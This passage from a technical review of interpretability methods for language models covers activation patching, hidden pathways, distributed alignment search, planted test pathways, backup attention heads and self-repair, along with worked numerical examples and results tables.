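| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.79 | 57% |

Estimating effects with the wrong replacement almost eliminated the rank correlation. Noise among tiny effects doesn't fully explain this, because even among the 100 connections with the largest effects, the correlation for mean replacement was 0.13 with the zero-based estimate, compared with 0.78 with the mean-based estimate.

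Even so, the mismatched estimates usually ranked the important connections near the top. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen important connection scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, with 0.5 expected by chance. For mean replacement, the AUROC was 0.933 with the zero-based estimate and 0.970 with the matching one. A gradient score can therefore help shortlist components for a different intervention, but its size is meaningful only for the replacement it was calculated for.

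### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An intervention that produces an unnatural state doesn't always affect the conclusion. Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural states harmless to many claims if later computation doesn't respond to it. Formally, a change v has no effect on a function ψ over a set of states X if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. For example, if later layers respond only to the sign of a value, changing it from 5 to 2 doesn't change their output, even if 2 never naturally occurs with the rest of the state.

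A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. In one of their examples, a network assigns a state to class A if this score is above zero:

ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural states in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A common intervention adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to move a state from B to A. Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The score rises from 0 to 0.5, and the network classifies the state as A. The whole increase comes from the third ReLU, which is zero for all four natural states.

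Grant and colleagues check this result by moving the patched state to the nearest blend of natural class-A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score falls back to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural states. But the blend isn't a natural state either, and the network doesn't assign it to class A, which weakens the check. The check also rules out the patch of the other class-B state, even though that patch works through the first ReLU, as the natural state (1, 0, 1, 0) does.

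A patch can also leave the behaviour unchanged in every context tested and then change it in another. In an extension of the example, the patched network switches to a third class when a context signal rises above 0.75. On natural states, the signal never causes this switch below 1.

A hidden pathway is a serious objection to the claim that the network normally produces the output in the same way as it does under the intervention. It doesn't undermine the claim that the intervention can control the output. Grant and colleagues reduce the risk of hidden pathways by training interventions to produce states close to averages of natural states with the intended properties. This reduces both harmless and pernicious divergences, but hidden pathways may remain.

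### A patch through a dormant pathway

Hidden pathways are a particular concern when a method learns what to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction, written as a vector u of length 1, and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it. If d is the displacement for the whole activation, DAS changes a to

a + (u · d)u.

Training adjusts u so that the patched network gives the answer that belongs to the other input.

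In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that patching a network's internal state can change its output through a dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recounts the simplest example from that earlier work, a linear network that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. h₂ is dormant because it is 0 for every input, though changing it would change the output. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

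Suppose we patch from x = 0 to x = 1 along the direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The full displacement between the two states is d = (1, 0, 1), so u · d = 1/√2 and the patched state is (½, ½, 0). The output becomes 1, as it would if we had replaced the whole state, although h₃ is still 0. Because u combines the first two components, the difference in h₁ between the two inputs also changes h₂, which is normally dormant.

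Patching the three numbers separately gives effects of 0, 0 and 1, which correctly identifies h₃. The problem arises only when a direction combines one number that varies and another that affects the output. Comparing the learned patch with its gradient estimate wouldn't reveal the problem, because the estimate is exact in a linear network.

Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Makelov and colleagues also found such a direction in an MLP layer, on the task of naming who receives an object. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

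Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote them as describing well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, report that Wu and colleagues also disputed how common these cases are in practice. Both sides have a point about what the effect means. The direction in the example does control the output, which is a fact about the network's structure. But the effect gives no evidence that the network normally carries x through h₂, which is what most users of DAS want to know. Only measurements can show how often this happens in trained networks.

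### Learned directions that exceed the whole activation

Patching along a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. This may look like a sign that the direction isolates a concept more cleanly, but Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the training objective alone can produce it. To a linear approximation, patching along u changes the metric by

(∇M · u)(u · d).

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to ∇M · d, the attribution patching estimate for the whole activation. One direction's effect can therefore exceed that estimate only if the other directions' effects add up to a negative number.

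For example, let the displacement be (1, 0) and the gradient (1, 1), so that patching the whole activation changes the metric by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between them changes the metric by 1.207, and patching only along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway patch moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354), so it changes the second coordinate, which the real change of input does not change. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes the metric by 0.5.

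DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. When every input pair has the same gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average displacement, the largest effect of any single direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of patching the whole activation. The median angle just before the output was 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

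Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. When they trained DAS with cross-entropy, which maximises the desired answer's probability, the learned directions had median effects 1.6 to 3.0 times as large as this total effect, depending on the model. They then trained DAS from the same starting points to match the total effect instead. The median difference from the total effect fell to 3%, so most of the excess came from the cross-entropy objective.

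They found the same pattern in earlier layers of six smaller models. They compared DAS with whole-activation patching at 18,221 locations, where a location is a layer and a part of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At one verb in a film review, patching the whole activation produced 9% of the total effect, while DAS produced 86%. At 4,300 locations, DAS significantly changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

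Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-activation effect next to every learned one. This comparison exposes inflated effects but can't show that the mechanism is right. For instance, the misleading direction through h₂ would pass because it has the same effect as the whole state. The whole-activation patch may also create an unnatural state, since it leaves other positions in the text unchanged. In Pythia-410M, patching two words at one layer produced about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

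### Planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches work through the wrong mechanism, so Liu and Chen built hidden pathways into four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They used two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king".

Each pathway starts with a ReLU that responds to one direction in a later layer's input. Liu and Chen set its threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produces. The pathway is therefore silent on every prompt, but an intervention can push the state past the threshold and activate it. They planted 24 of these units at a time, in four versions:

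- New units that affect the answer directly.
- Units that drive one existing neuron.
- Units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- Units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

For every intervention, the study compared the model's answer with the pathways switched on and off. If a patch gave the desired answer only when the pathways were on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The comparison covered 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including full activation patches, differences between class averages and several kinds of DAS.

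Measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones was a poor way to detect successes that came through a planted pathway. Among successful interventions, the distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, worse than chance, and no higher than 0.62 on either task. Successes through a planted pathway often lay closer to the natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a small, ordinary-looking change can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the natural mechanism often requires a larger one.

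Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 but only 0.28 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B. This inconsistency is a problem for tools such as the one in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) for models that score language-model responses. That tool labels a patch pernicious if this distance and the patch's effect are both large. Successful patches generally have large effects, so the tool would have to rely mostly on the distance to tell genuine successes from false ones.

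### Testing the layers after the patch

Liu and Chen's own test looks for unnatural activity after the patch:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Rerun the patched network, forcing each neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the answer's lead disappears, and divide by the typical lead on natural prompts.

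For example, if the patched answer leads by 4 logits before clamping and 1 after, and the typical lead is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. The table gives the AUROC for identifying wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" pathways are the three versions that can push individual neurons out of range. The last column is for a variant that moves each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping it.

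| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Variant, in-range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
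| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways result partly from how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. A new unit that is always inactive on natural prompts has a range of zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost their definition of such a success. They treat these pathways as a basic check and the in-range ones as the real test. On in-range pathways, clamping usually did much worse, and the variant helped in some cases but failed on pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

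Training an intervention made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, those pathways supplied most of the lead in 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, they then added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, which cut this share from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples, compared with 94% to 98% without it.

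The penalty didn't help when DAS was prevented from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but on the pronoun task with visible pathways, at least 92% of its remaining successes were still mainly due to the pathways. A direction that works after the main signal is excluded is therefore poor evidence of a second natural mechanism.

### Unmodified models

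Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often hidden pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the original models. They counted an intervention as suspicious if its score was above 1. For full patches, differences between class averages, and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions were suspicious in any model and task.

Another experiment tested a restricted DAS that couldn't use the ordinary DAS direction or the direction in which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. This suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond those two directions, and that success without them doesn't have to involve a hidden pathway.

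In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on subject-verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns were suspicious under the same restriction. All of them came from patches at the last token, where no full patch was suspicious. They depended on neurons that are active on natural prompts but that the patch pushed outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because clamping can exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to the clamping. The original model also has no pathway to switch off as a check.

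The low rates elsewhere are evidence only about pathways that the test can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways.

The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss pathways that run through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results suggest this gap is serious. At the 4,300 locations where only DAS had a significant effect, holding the attention weights at their original values removed 75% of the combined effect.

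## Redundancy and backup components

Even an exact patch that leaves the network in a natural state can show no effect for a component that contributes heavily to the output, if other components can supply what it normally supplies. Researchers call this redundancy. The term covers several arrangements, only some of which make gradients and interventions disagree.

### Three toy models

In these models, a and b are the values of two components, y is the metric, and deleting a component means setting it to zero.

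Suppose either of the two components is enough to produce the full output. Let y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. The slope with respect to each component is zero, and deleting either one leaves y at 1, so the gradient estimate is exact for each single deletion. The estimate for deleting both is also zero, but deleting both lowers y from 1 to 0.

Now suppose the output is the larger of two values, y = max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.9. The slope with respect to a is 1, so the gradient estimate for deleting a is −1. The true change is only −0.1, because b becomes the maximum once a falls below 0.9. This is an ordinary approximation error, and averaging the gradient along the patch path corrects it.

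Finally, suppose b responds to a. Let y = a + b and b = 1 − 0.7a, with a = 1. At the start, b is 0.3 and y is 1.3. Deleting a raises b to 1, so y falls by only 0.3. If b had stayed at 0.3, y would have fallen by 1. The direct effect of a is therefore 1 and its total effect is 0.3. The gradient is also 0.3, because substituting for b gives the straight line y = 1 + 0.3a.

| Model | Gradient estimate for deleting a | Deleting a | Deleting b | Deleting both |
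| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| max(a, b) | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| a + b, with b = 1 − 0.7a | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

Linear compensation can't explain why a gradient and an ablation disagree, because it makes the direct effect differ from the total effect, and both methods measure the total effect.

In every row, even the last, where every relationship is linear, the loss from deleting both components is larger than the sum of the losses from deleting each one alone. A large joint loss is a sign of redundancy, but it doesn't show which kind.

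### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known backup components are in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how the model does the indirect object identification (IOI) task, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which arrives at the right answer, "Mary", in three main steps:

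1. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. Two induction heads produce a similar signal by another route, with the help of previous token heads.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. The three name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, where L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9.

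Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, work against the name movers by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers, and speculate that the heads make the model less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong.

The researchers used path patching to find heads that affect the output directly. This method replaces a head's activation only along chosen paths through the network. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. To remove a head, they used mean ablation, which replaces its activation with the average over sentences of the same kind.

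"Interpretability in the Wild" checked for missing heads by removing all three name movers at once. The researchers expected the model to fail, but the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching with those heads removed and found other heads that were now writing the right name to the output. They selected the eight with the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers.

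Before the removal, four of these eight heads closely resembled the name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and the other two favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues chose all eight for their shared role in the damaged model.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these heads compensate. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response prevents some of the damage. This further drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other components compensate when the backups cannot.

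### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it could have contributed in GPT-2.

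McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared two effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. They measured the direct effect by applying the model's output matrix to the layer's own output, and the total effect by ablation, replacing the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares the effect of ablating a layer with that layer's direct effect on the output. In most layers, ablation had the smaller effect, which was unexpected because it also disrupts later layers that rely on the ablated one. For example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

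The output of later MLP layers also changed. In the intact model, many of these layers lowered the logit of the leading answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer no longer promoted the answer, these MLP layers lowered its logit less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers.

The compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect that the ablation removed. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, a straight line explained 92% of the variance. This resembles the toy model with b = 1 − 0.7a, but the line was fitted across different prompts, each with a complete ablation. A component that is inactive until an ablation, then replaces 70% of the removed effect, would produce the same line. To distinguish the two, researchers need to vary the size of the intervention on one component.

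### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and IOI sentences are narrow tests, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at general text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They ablated one attention head at a time, using its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

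For example, if ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 from the correct token's logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

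One mechanism requires no later head or neuron at all. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the final layer normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the scaling divisors before and after the ablation, this changes the logit by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without the 2% rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

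Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one Pythia-160M head, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tested tokens when they replaced its output with activations from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Some of the apparent compensation can therefore depend on the choice of replacement.

They also traced some of the erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons contribute on different prompts. In another model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

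### Less suppression or more support

Self-repair can come from components that help more or from components that do less harm. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separates the two on the IOI task by zeroing the heads that retrieve the right name and splitting the repair exactly into three parts: weaker suppression by heads like the negative name movers, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation.

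When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, repair restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from suppressing heads subtracting less from the answer's logit and 0.51 came from other components, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The suppressing heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they could contribute at most 0.41 to the repair unless they began to promote the answer.

Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models repaired less of the loss from ablation. After they removed heads whose direct contributions totalled 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up for the whole loss, whereas Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38 logits. This was partly because the smaller model had much more suppression to release (1.1 logits, compared with 0.2). On this task, at least, a single ablation understates a component's direct contribution less in the larger models.

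### Ablation as a dose

An ablation compares two settings of a component, so it can't show whether later components respond gradually or only once the original signal has gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu addressed this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) by turning a component's signal down in steps. They argue that later components respond to the signal all the time, so an ablation reveals an existing relationship rather than triggering an emergency response in the form of self-repair.

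In their main experiments, they asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference between the verdicts on true and false statements.

For a core neuron, let m be the midpoint of its activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

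a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the partner statement.

Every ordinary ablation has a dose on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and Δ is −2, so a(λ) = 4 + λ. Setting the neuron to its midpoint is a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to 0, is a dose of −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. The dose from zero ablation is different for every pair of statements.

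To measure how a later component responds, the researchers first set the core to a dose. They then replaced the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and measured how much this lowered the model's preference for the right verdict. They describe this contribution, E, as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the component passes the signal on, and they call it a relay.

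For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted values are −0.195 for "own" and −0.653 for γ. The fitted line gives a contribution of −0.85 in the normal model, −0.20 with the signal removed and +0.46 with it reversed. The neuron works against the right verdict in the normal model, but less so when the signal is removed.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 later components (neurons and parts of attention heads) whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The mix may differ among components they didn't select this way.

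A component counted as following the law if it only had a slope reliably different from zero. Such a slope shows that the component responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. The evidence for linearity comes from doses of ½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues left out of the fit. The line explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. However, a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, after adjusting for measurement noise. They acknowledge that the test supports a smooth, nearly linear response but does not favour a line over other smooth curves.

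The law covers only doses between −1 and 1, because the response usually levels off beyond full reversal. This range excludes many zero ablations.

The fitted points are also averages over roughly 480 to 600 pairs of statements, so they could rise gradually even if a component switched on sharply at a different dose for each pair. Plotting the response for single pairs would show whether this happens. Ahmad and colleagues have separate evidence that the responses are built into the models, because the alignment between a core neuron's output weights and a later component's input weights predicted the size of γ fairly well (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82).

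They also report that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%. The tasks and measures differ, and removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while reversing a signal does not necessarily do so.

### What it means for a backup to switch on

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, with two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they can respond. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. The steepest slope by far was −0.886, for the negative name mover L10H7. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.018 and −0.127.

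The idea that self-repair releases a standing opposition fits L10H7 well, since that head lowers the right name's logit in the intact model. It fits the backup name movers less well, because Gong and colleagues found that these heads already favoured the right name before any removal, with a combined direct contribution of 0.57. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal fades. In the toy model, b also has a negative slope, yet it contributes 0.3 while a is intact and 1 after a is deleted.

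Both results count against the idea that backup components are idle until the main components fail. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, even without ablation. "Backup" better describes what these heads do on IOI sentences than their purpose in the network.

Three of the ten IOI heads did not meet the test, two because they barely responded and one, L11H10, because its response was curved. The curve became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled L10H7, which suggests that L11H10 had been responding to the name movers through L10H7. Mean ablation of L9H6 falls outside the law's range for 40% of sentence pairs, so the law may not describe the knockout that first revealed the backups.

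If compensation is close to linear, the gradient already includes it, so self-repair alone is no reason to expect attribution patching to disagree with an exact patch. Both methods may measure an effect much smaller than the head's direct effect. But if a backup component stayed inactive until some threshold, the gradient at the starting point would miss its response entirely.

### Finding the backups

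Gong and colleagues prove that some backups can't be found by scoring components one at a time in the intact model. In the toy model max(a, b), for example, when b = 0.9 and a is larger, the slope for b is zero and deleting b has no effect. A disconnected component with the same value would get the same scores. The importance of b becomes clear only after a is deleted.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. They tested how well this and other scores distinguish the eight backup name movers from the other heads. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

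| When the score is measured | Ablation | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact model | 0.603 | 0.665 |
| After removing the name movers | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| Change between the two | 0.941 | 0.938 |

The columns are almost the same. Exact ablation in the intact model did no better than the best gradient score (AtP\* with GradDrop), and a gradient score that compared the two states found the backups about as well as ablation did. Replacing gradients with exact patches would not have helped, because the results depended on the state of the rest of the network.

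The scores in the last row probably overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues had chosen these eight heads for their influence after the removal. In 12 tests on other sets of heads, Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with a direct measurement of how much repair each head did. The agreement was positive in 11 of the tests but averaged only 0.123. A researcher also has to name the main components before using the method.

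### Softmax and the remaining keys

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. Attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one key's score moves weight to the other keys. If their values carry the same information, the head's output barely changes. Edin, Csordás and colleagues call this attention self-repair in *GIM* (2025).

In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first position moves all the weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third, and the output falls to 0. This is the same pattern as min(1, a + b).

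The gradient is zero too. When each value is a single number, the slope of the output with respect to one position's score is

weight × (value − output).

The first position has a value of 1 and the output is 1, so the slope is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The slope is close to zero whenever all the positions with substantial weight carry similar information. AtP\*'s exact recalculation of the softmax doesn't change this, because the true effect of patching one score is also close to zero.

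Edin and colleagues want both positions to receive credit. They compare the positions to two soldiers in a firing squad who each fire a fatal shot and are both responsible, even though neither shot was necessary. They argue that a component that starts to contribute only after an ablation should receive no credit, just as an illness that would have killed the prisoner later did not cause his death.

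Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), changes backpropagation in three ways:

- It runs the model normally, but recomputes the attention weights for the backward pass after dividing the scores by a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly.
- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant.
- It divides the gradient by 2 wherever the network multiplies two varying quantities together, so that they share the credit.

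The effect of the temperature is easy to see with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same three values. The normal weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the slope for the first score is 0.0045. Dividing the scores by 2 changes the weights to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. With these weights, the slope formula gives 0.030.

The table compares the true changes in output when the scores are lowered to 0 with estimates from the two slopes. The estimates leave out GIM's other modifications.

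| Scores lowered to 0 | True change | Normal slope | Slope with flatter weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First only | −0.009 | −0.018 | −0.119 |
| First and second | −0.324 | −0.036 | −0.237 |

The flatter weights estimate the joint change much better but overestimate the single change by a factor of about 14. GIM's scores are therefore closer to a share of the redundant positions' combined effect, and they are not more accurate estimates of a patch effect.

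Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in real models by removing a head's two largest scores separately and together. They compared GIM with other gradient methods on seven models and six text classification and question answering datasets. GIM was usually best at identifying important input tokens, although another method, AttnLRP, was better in some cases. For internal components of Llama-3.2-1B, GIM was clearly better in early layers, but integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones.

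These tests cumulatively remove the highest-scoring items and measure how much the output changes, so they favor a method that credits every member of a redundant group. They would not reveal the exaggerated single effects. The higher temperature sometimes made results worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the researchers acknowledge that it may improve the others for reasons unrelated to self-repair.

### Removing several components at once

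Ye's experiments on small transformers show how much a group of components can matter even when each one seems dispensable. Ye attributes the low correlation between gradients and ablation effects on list sorting to redundancy, and tested this explanation in the sorting networks using "Gradient Bloats", components that rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, out of 20. Most of the attention heads among them were in the second of the four layers.

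Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares it with the average loss for one component. An additive prediction for the group would be the sum of the individual losses.

Ye doesn't give the number of components removed from each network. The counts by layer add up to 35 attention heads across ten networks, or 3.5 per network, which gives a forecast of about 11 points. The joint loss is then about four times the forecast, or less if the groups also included MLP layers. In a separate test, Ye removed only the two most extreme Gradient Bloats from each network, and accuracy fell by 25.4 points, again about four times the forecast of 6.2.

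A fourfold excess is still substantial, but it is an average, and the networks varied widely. In two networks, joint removal reduced accuracy from over 70% to zero, even though single removals changed it by less than three points on average. In another, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, so if the group had two or more members, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the single losses.

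The excess doesn't show that the components compensate for one another, because the way accuracy was scored could also produce it. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right, so accuracy has a threshold. Suppose the right number leads by 2.5 logits and three components each supply 1 logit of that lead. Removing any one of them leaves the answer correct, but removing all three makes it wrong. The joint effect on accuracy is then large and the individual effects are zero, even though the components' contributions to the logits just add up. Measuring the change in logits would distinguish this from compensation.

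Redundancy also doesn't explain why these components had large gradients, since redundant components in min(1, a + b) have slopes of zero. Ye's weight gradients don't estimate patch effects, and they tend to be largest on lists that the network gets wrong, whereas an ablation can lower accuracy only on lists that the network gets right. Ye also doesn't report removing the whole group at once for list reversal, so it remains unclear whether redundancy explains the difference between the two tasks.

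## Components whose effects depend on one another

An exact patch is the usual standard for judging a gradient estimate, but one component can have several exact patch effects. A researcher can put its counterfactual activation into the clean run (noising) or its clean activation into the counterfactual run (denoising). Both interventions exchange the same two values, but the rest of the network is in a different state each time, and the component's effect may depend on that state.

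### Necessary and sufficient components

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the component is sufficient to restore it. They illustrate the difference with logic gates in which components A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual.

If the output is A AND B, it is 1 only when both components are 1. Noising A lowers it from 1 to 0, but denoising A does nothing, because B is still 0. If the output is A OR B, one component is enough, so noising A does nothing while B is still 1, but denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the case where the output is the sum of A and B.

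| Output | Fall from noising A | Rise from denoising A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 |

A component can be "sufficient" even if it performs only part of the computation. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". With random words as the counterfactual, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of every earlier step.

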